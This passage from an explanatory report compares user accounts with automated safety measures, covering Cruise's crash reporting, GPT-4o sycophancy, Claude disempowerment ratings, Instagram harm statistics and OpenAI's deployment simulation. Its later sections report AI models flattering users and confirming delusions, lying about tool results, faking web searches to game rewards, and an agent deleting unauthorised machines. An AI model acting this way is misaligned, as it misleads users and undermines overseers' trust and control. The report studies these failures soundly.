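They are also weak evidence about driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Waymo's was lower than that of human ride-hail drivers, while the rate for Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, was significantly higher. Even for Waymo, the IIHS study excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate. It covers less than a third of the 170.7 million miles that Waymo had driven by the end of 2025, and it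 doesn't measure how later software performs.

### Why severe crashes are easier to compare

Uncertainty about the reporting rate matters much less for severe crashes, because they rarely go unreported. Suppose the police hear about 90% to 100% of crashes in which an airbag deploys. Human drivers' true rate of these crashes is then at most 11% above the recorded rate. If the police hear about only 40% to 70% of minor crashes, the true rate is 43% to 150% above the recorded rate.

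Airbag deployments are also easy to identify in both records, and nobody has to judge whether the damage was serious enough to report. Teoh and colleagues treated every deployment as reportable, whatever else the narrative described, because it points to a faster impact and airbags are expensive to replace. But severe crashes are rare, so a study restricted to them has fewer cases and wider margins of error. The IIHS sample contained no fatal crashes, and 50 million miles is too few to show much about the risk of death.

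Towing is a less reliable sign of severity than an airbag deployment. A tow suggests serious damage to an ordinary car, but operators also tow driverless cars that can't continue on their own, perhaps because of a broken sensor. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car needed towing and 159 after which the other vehicle did. Damage alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the automated car was usually the one that got hit, often while stationary. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, automated cars appeared to have more than ten times the human share of reversing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the sample.

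Injury comparisons have a different problem. Driverless cars are often empty, which means fewer people get hurt but isn't evidence that the cars drive better. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo, but Jang found that just over half of crashed driverless cars had no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

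### What Cruise left out of its reports

A driverless car may log a crash automatically, but researchers depend on a narrative written by a person at the company. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify crashes from these narratives. In 26 crashes, the separate field for where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only 7 of them that way, even though Jang had instructed it to consider only the physical contact. Jang attributes this to the model picking up the operators' way of describing events. Narratives also leave out facts that appear elsewhere on the same form. Of 512 reports that named a police agency, 237 had narratives that didn't mention the police.

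The most serious known omission is from October 2023. A hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The car stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise explained that the car pulled forward because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The cameras had recorded what happened, but the software misinterpreted it, so an automatically generated report might have been wrong too.

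Cruise employees met NHTSA by video call the next morning. Their spoken summary left out the dragging, and when they tried to show the recording, that part didn't play, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day. But its written report that afternoon and its follow-up report on October 11 both omitted the dragging, although the form asks what happened after the crash. Cruise added the dragging in an update on November 3, a month after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

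Fortune (2024) reports that by then California had revoked Cruise's driverless permit and the company had suspended driverless operations nationwide. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the firm criticised the company but said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

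NHTSA's data always included the crash, so a simple count of crashes would have been right. But the first two reports left out the car's own contribution to the woman's injuries, which was the most important fact for judging its safety. A researcher who read only those reports would have learned that another driver had thrown a pedestrian in front of a Cruise car, and might reasonably have concluded that the car had done little wrong.

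The video made it possible to prove the omission, which would have been much harder with only witnesses' memories. Cruise later reviewed its other reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA also made the company report its mileage by zip code every 90 days, which the general order still doesn't require of any other company.

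## When users' accounts and automated measures disagree, which is right?

Users of chatbots and social media can disagree with automated measures about whether anything bad happened. A user may enjoy a conversation that harms her, or be distressed by a message that breaks no rule. A car crash, by contrast, is the same event whether a sensor logs it or a driver reports it.

### GPT-4o: good scores, happy users and uneasy testers

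On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The automated tests had given little warning. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality, "generally looked good". Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and a few high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The scores may well have been accurate for what the tests covered.

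The human evidence came from three groups of people, who gave three different impressions.

Ordinary users liked the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of them in an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product.

OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less happy. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

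After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started the full rollback on Monday. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its concern came from complaints and how much from internal signals, so the episode is only moderate evidence that complaints reveal problems that tests miss.

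Before the release, OpenAI chose to trust the users' ratings over the testers' unease, which it later described as "the wrong call". The choice is understandable because the ratings were measured preferences, while the unease was a vague feeling among a few employees, and testers presumably also dislike some changes that turn out to be harmless.

But the ratings were not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, so the model had partly learned to write answers that earn a thumbs-up. The A/B test then counted thumbs-up as one of its measures. A model that has learned to please one set of raters will probably please the next set too, even if its answers are no better. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check.

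Users approved of the model in the test but objected to it a few days later. One possible reason is that a rating usually concerns a single answer, and a single flattering answer is pleasant. People may notice the flattery only after dozens of answers, or when they compare the answers they got with other people's.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release if testers' impressions were bad, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a launch. But returning to the earlier version of GPT-4o didn't end the problem. ChatGPT falsely reassured Allan Brooks for three weeks in May, after the rollback.

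### Claude: conversations that users rate highly and a grader doesn't

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has much more data on whether people approve of answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million Claude conversations. It defines this as a user coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really her own, or acting against her own values.

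They worked in three steps:

1. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025.
2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment.

A conversation counts as severe for "reality distortion" if Claude confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information. This happened in about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the sample. In one group of these, users described elaborate plots against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

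The rate varies widely by subject, which the average does not show. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the average would fall without making people who ask about their marriages any safer.

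To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for disempowerment and four for related factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to identify broad patterns, but it is weak evidence for a rate as low as 0.076%. If the grader wrongly rated as severe one in 150 of the 110,233 conversations that reached it, those mistakes would account for about 730 of the 1,140 severe ratings. The small model erred in the other direction, throwing out about 12% of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating for disempowerment or a related factor. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figures as precise.

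These ratings measure the potential for harm. A transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe or do, so the researchers searched separately for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values, such as sending a message they later regretted, in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice has little reason to return and say so.

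To measure users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment and across subject areas, so more generous ratings of personal conversations don't fully explain it.

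The raters had chosen to give feedback and may not resemble other users. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The result therefore suggests that users don't find distortion unpleasant enough to mark it down, but it doesn't establish that they prefer it.

The ratings are more informative where there were signs of actual harm. Users who had adopted a false belief gave Claude more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't fit their values gave far fewer, and many of them expressed regret. Summaries of their conversations include phrases such as "you made me do stupid things". People seem able to report harm once they recognise it, but they can't recognise the harm of a false belief while they still hold it, so someone who thinks Claude has exposed a conspiracy against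 him, for example, is grateful to Claude.

A grader has an advantage over the user because it isn't the one being misled. But it has only the transcript. A woman who says that her former partner is following her may be right, and the grader can't check.

High ratings matter more if companies train models on them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a model that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and used the preference model to pick the best answer to each prompt. This did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Raw thumbs-up data might have made them more common, which would fit OpenAI's account that a broader reward signal restrained sycophancy until user ratings diluted that signal.

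In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Claude may have become worse, but the raters may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave a thumbs-down for a failed task, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback.

### Instagram: few bad views, many affected teenagers

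Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, publishes an estimate of the share of all content views that were of rule-breaking content, which it calls prevalence. It samples views, and reviewers label each one as breaking the rules or not. Sometimes two people review the same sample, and a third settles any disagreement. Prevalence therefore relies on human judgment, but it comes from a fixed procedure and doesn't depend on users complaining. Meta has also started using AI tools to help measure it, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

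Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric and the way it could "most objectively evaluate" its progress. Prevalence is better than the "proactive rate", the share of removed content that software found before anyone reported it, which had passed 97% for hate speech. If a site has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 100, of which software found 97, its proactive rate is 97% even though 900 posts are still up. Facebook acknowledged that the proactive rate doesn't show what the company misses.

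Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06% of views. Meta also ran an internal survey that year about users' experiences in the previous seven days. The Record reports that the survey covered about 238,000 people and that 13% of Instagram users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances that week.

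Arturo Béjar, who had led Facebook's work on user safety and later returned as a consultant, sent the survey's findings to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021. Two years later he told a US Senate subcommittee that 11% of children had answered yes when asked whether anyone had done things such as threaten, insult, disrespect or exclude them in the past week (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

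Senator Richard Blumenthal accused Meta of hiding this. He contrasted the company's claim that bullying was only 0.08% of content with the 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds who faced it every week. The 0.08% appears to be the figure Meta (2022) gave for Facebook in the third quarter of 2022, when Instagram's was 0.04% to 0.05%. The comparison therefore mixes two platforms and two years. It also compares Meta's percentage of views with the survey's percentage of people.

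The units alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.05% of views are harmful and that each person has 1,000 views a week, each independent of the others:

chance that one view is harmless = 0.9995

chance that all 1,000 are harmless = 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

chance of at least one harmful view = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39

So 39% of people see something harmful in a given week, even though 99.95% of views are harmless. The chance would be 5% for someone with 100 views a week and 78% for someone with 3,000.

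Harmful views aren't independent, because bullies pick on the same victims repeatedly. If 1,000 people have 1,000 views each, 500 of those million views are harmful, and the number of people affected depends on how the 500 are distributed among them.

| How the 500 harmful views fall | People affected | Share of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 393 | 39% |
| Four or five to each person affected | about 110 | 11% |
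| Ten to each person affected | 50 | 5% |
| A hundred to each person affected | 5 | 0.5% |

Prevalence is 0.05% in every row, so that figure and a survey result of 11% can both be correct. The Hill's *Former Meta staffer’s allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill* reports that a Meta spokesman, Stone, made much the same defence, saying the two types of data were different and did not conflict. He added that surveys like Béjar's had led to new features, such as warnings on comments.

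That defence works for bullying, at least arithmetically. It is much less reassuring about sexual advances, because Meta's prevalence figure excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. If a stranger propositions a 13-year-old in a private message, the sample can't include that message, whatever units the figure uses.

Béjar objected mainly to Meta's definition of harm. He argued that the company put nearly all its effort into enforcing narrow rules, whether or not this reduced the harm teenagers experienced. He wanted Meta to ask them directly whether they had received an unwanted advance in the last seven days, because "they are going to know". A message may look innocent to a reviewer even though the girl who received it knows what the sender wants. Béjar also said that automated systems are only as good as their inputs, and that a child had no way to tell Instagram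 that a message made her uncomfortable.

Meta acknowledged in its 2021 report that reviewers often can't tell bullying from a joke without knowing the people involved, and that it sometimes needs the victim to report a post before removing it. Reviewers who label a random sample of views often won't have a victim's report, so the prevalence figure probably misses some bullying.

The survey also had weaknesses. Its bullying question covered being disrespected or left out, which many teenagers would report after an ordinary week at school. Some respondents may have counted an advance from ten days earlier, though the survey asked only about the past week. People who had a bad experience may also have been more willing to answer. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share of young users receiving sexual advances would be about 7% instead of 13%. That is still one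 in fourteen every week, so a fairly large bias wouldn't change the conclusion that the problem was common. Béjar testified that he had asked 20 or 30 people at the company to point out errors in his data, and that none did.

Measured prevalence can also change when users' experiences don't. Instagram's figure for nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise by about half at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this to changes in how it trains the reviewers who label the content and how it organises their work.

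On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had violated parts of the state's Unfair Practices Act. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. The jury counted thousands of violations, for a total penalty of $375 million. Meta's lawyers said that the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful content, according to PBS, and Meta said it would appeal. KANW's *New Mexico jury overwhelmingly sides with state* reports that in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm to young people, and that Meta has asked him to amend the order. The verdict doesn't establish how many teenagers receive sexual advances.

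### ChatGPT: users in crisis and families in court

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people fall into more than one group. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

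OpenAI warns that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve, and that they include some false alarms. In the same post, OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This agreement rate doesn't show how well OpenAI can identify users in crisis.

The shares of users and messages differ here, much as those of people and views did on Instagram. Worrying messages came from 0.07% of users but made up only 0.01% of messages. If the average user sends 30 messages a week, worrying messages scattered at random would come from about 0.3% of users. The published 0.07% would then mean that they were concentrated in fewer people, who sent about four each. Reporting only the share of messages would make the problem look seven times smaller than reporting the share of users.

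Lawsuits and press accounts provide a very different kind of evidence. The Australian Psychological Society describes OpenAI's estimates alongside the case of a family who allege that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. The allegation is one side's account and doesn't establish what caused the death. But it concerns what the chatbot did and what happened afterwards, which OpenAI's percentages don't cover.

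The 0.15% estimate includes everyone who shows signs of distress, whatever the cause. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will always have some who are suicidal. ChatGPT may have helped many of them. If it made things worse for one in a thousand, that would be 1,200 people a week, but the estimate would still be 0.15%, the same as if it had helped them all. Finding out how ChatGPT affects them would require a comparison, perhaps with similar people who don't use it. The lawsuits don't provide one, because people whom a chatbot has helped don't sue.

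So the estimates and the lawsuits don't really contradict each other. OpenAI's post contains a closer comparison, which used both clinicians and automated tests to assess how well a new version of GPT-5 replied to people in distress. The automated tests measured the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards, which the table converts into the fall in replies that didn't meet them.

| Type of conversation | Fall in bad replies, automated test | Fall in bad replies, clinicians | Fall in bad replies, estimate from real use |
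|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 42% | about 80% |

All three methods showed an improvement, but the clinicians' ratings showed the smallest one in every row. Part of the gap may come from the clinicians comparing the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. The tests also measured compliance with written guides that OpenAI had used to teach the model, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides more fully than it satisfied the clinicians. OpenAI could separate these explanations by having clinicians rate the previous GPT-5 on the same conversations.

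The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so none of these percentages measures how likely an ordinary person in distress is to get a bad reply. OpenAI's estimate from real use comes closer to measuring this, but it depends on first identifying the relevant conversations, which introduces errors.

### How to decide which to believe

If the two figures have different units, they need to be converted before they can be compared. Blumenthal's comparison no longer looks like proof of deception once the number of views a teenager has in a week is taken into account. The conversion also depends on how concentrated the harm is. Outsiders usually can't see this, so a company that publishes a share of views should also publish the share of people affected. Prevalence can show whether Meta is getting better at removing posts that break its rules, but the survey is the better guide to how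 many teenagers have bad experiences in a given week.

Users' accounts and automated measures would sometimes disagree even if both were perfect, because they measure different things. A perfect count of rule-breaking public posts would still leave out a sexual advance in a private message. More data won't settle which one is right, because that depends on the decision. A parent wondering whether to let a 13-year-old join Instagram needs the survey, while an auditor checking whether Meta enforces its own rules needs the prevalence figure. For the same reason, an estimate of how many ChatGPT users are suicidal can't confirm or refute a family's claim about what the chatbot told their son.

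Users' ratings deserve less trust when the harm is one that people can't notice or don't mind at first. A grader, a clinician or a friend may then be a better judge. But anyone can dismiss satisfied users by claiming to know what is good for them, so that claim needs evidence. Later regret and beliefs that turn out to be false are both good evidence. Without either, a high rating may simply mean that the person wanted advice and was glad to get it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Asking the same users again a month later would help to distinguish those who were harmed from those who simply wanted advice.

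A blind spot in a test is harder to notice because the scores look good. One way to find it is to run the test on a case that should fail. OpenAI could have trained a model to be sycophantic and put it through the release process. If that model had passed, the company would have known that the process did not detect sycophancy. The offline scores gave OpenAI no reason to discount the testers' unease, even though it was vague. The only evidence against the testers was the A/B result, which came from users who liked being flattered.

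## Do automated tests before release predict what happens afterwards?

OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good, but four days after the release began, the company was withdrawing it. Most safety tests can't prevent this kind of surprise because their designers pick difficult or hostile prompts, which show how a model behaves under pressure but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which estimates that rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what OpenAI measured after release.

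### How deployment simulation works

The researchers replay old conversations with the new model, in five steps:

1. They take a random sample of users' messages to the current model and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in place of the current model's reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
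4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grader's instructions for each kind, and count the replies it flags. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Real users wrote the messages, so the mix of subjects is realistic, and models classify replays as tests about as rarely as they do real conversations. But the new model writes only one reply per conversation, so a replay can't show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

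This could still matter for a case like Allan Brooks's, which developed over three weeks. If the old model had already led a user into a delusion, the replay would show whether the new model goes along with it, but not whether the new model would lead a user into one in a conversation that the old model had kept sensible.

### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. More than half came from two weeks of GPT-5.4. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

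OpenAI left out a lot of its traffic:

- users who hadn't allowed the company to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- its own employees' conversations
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build products on the models
- Codex, its coding agent
- conversations with file attachments.

Someone with an embarrassing or frightening problem may well choose a Temporary Chat, so the sample could include too few of the most sensitive conversations. The rates measured after release come from the same filtered traffic, so comparing them with the forecasts can't reveal any error that the exclusions cause.

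The researchers preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. Two were that the simulation would be more accurate than each of two simpler forecasts. The no-change forecast assumes that the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the last one, and the other forecast comes from OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts, which are past conversations in which its models went wrong. The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies.

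The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes but not entirely before the release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers ran the simulation long after those models had come into use.

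### How accurate the forecasts were

In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts predicted this correctly in 7 of them.

That gap is less impressive than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where the models passed every prompt before and after, and the resulting ties counted as misses. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers simulated the others retrospectively. When the real change was smaller than 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

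OpenAI also can't know before a release which behaviours will change by a factor of 1.5, so it has to act on all the forecasts. Across all 27 comparable cases, the forecasts from the simulation were right in 20 and those from the difficult prompts in 16.

The size of the forecasts varied in quality too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5×, which means that for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the range, in flagged replies per 100,000:

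| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most useful forecast here is the one for lying about tools, which means inventing or misstating what a tool returned. The rate tripled, and anyone who assumed no change would have missed the increase. The forecast for emotional reliance was a slight fall, but the actual rate rose by a factor of two and a half.

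Across 60 forecasts for three models, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the no-change forecast, which requires no simulation.

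The formal test against the no-change forecast gave a similar result. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed little. This is expected, because a no-change forecast is already close when rates change little.

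A few common behaviours dominated that average. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. It would have come out ahead if the average had left out fabricated facts, so the test doesn't show that the simulation is better, but it is only weak evidence that it isn't.

The simulation's forecasts were closer than those based on the difficult prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). But the prompt-based forecasts were a weak comparison, because the researchers converted prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each behaviour through the results of only three earlier models. After seeing the outcomes, they also found a mistake in the prompt-based forecasts, and correcting it improved them. They therefore say that the result shouldn't count as confirmation of their hypothesis, even though p is below 0.05.

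Another correction also weakened the case for their forecasts. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look far worse than it was. The original March forecasts, the only ones made wholly before the release, didn't significantly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues disclosed all this by publishing every version of the results.

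### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator, then behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Human reports would probably never have revealed it, because a user who gets the right answer has no reason to complain, though she may wrongly think the answer came from a source.

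When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found the behaviour. They call this limited evidence that the audit works, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of behaviour, in line with the third hypothesis. That conclusion assumes the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

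Finding a behaviour before release is easier than forecasting how often it will occur afterwards. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The rate with GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a fall, but the rate rose.

The difference has two possible causes. Users may have had different conversations with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, or the simulation may not have reproduced the conditions ChatGPT runs in. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying real GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations then match those in real use, any remaining difference must come from the simulation or from chance.

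Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast is 5 per 100,000, the replay of the model's own conversations gives 10, and real use gives 40. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 2 and the simulation for a factor of 4, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 8. If one error raises the forecast and the other lowers it, they partly cancel, so a forecast can be right by luck.

The simulation was the main cause of the error for calculator hacking and of most of the other large errors. The researchers suspect this was mostly because they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. A behaviour that depends on a browser tool is probably sensitive to such differences. They estimate that their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5× with a perfectly realistic simulation, and they say they have since fixed the software problem.

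OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later group of models, supports this to some extent. When the company replayed GPT-5.5's conversations, the median error was 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, though chance didn't explain several of the misaligned-behaviour errors. The simulation of the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, found no calculator hacking. That is encouraging, but an earlier version of the method missed most of this behaviour in GPT-5.4.

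Changes in what people ask are harder to fix. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better. Even the most recent conversations can't include requests for a tool that doesn't exist yet.

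### Simulating agents that use tools

Agents are the hardest case for pre-release testing. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files as it goes. Researchers can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict, such as a leak of private data.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. When the agent asks to open a file or run a command, this model makes up a plausible result. It has a record of what the tools returned in the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The original record also helps it reproduce errors, such as a brief service outage, which matters because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

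The researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff. To check the realism, they gave GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated endings and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge a later simulation, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

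Some evidence suggests that these forecasts are accurate. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and stopped only when the user objected. OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low.

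OpenAI has kept using the method. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of tasks come from OpenAI's employees, who may give their agents different work than the public does and supervise them more closely.

### A version that outsiders can run

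Outsiders don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations, so they need a substitute such as WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released without their names. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly identified which of two models was better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

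This accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old, but it doesn't hold for every behaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six behaviours they consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. This figure can't be combined with the 2.44× average because it comes from an analysis that covers more models.

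Much of the problem comes from the conversations in WildChat. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user sent at most two messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Such short conversations give a model few opportunities to misreport its work on a long task. Outsiders who want to assess agents need a public collection of agents' work, and Sheahan and Carroll call on AI companies to help build and validate one.

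A model's reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from an honest mistake, but outsiders usually can't see that either. When the reasoning was hidden, the average error for misaligned behaviour in the paper rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. But a confident wrong answer looks the same from outside whether or not the model had doubts, and Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

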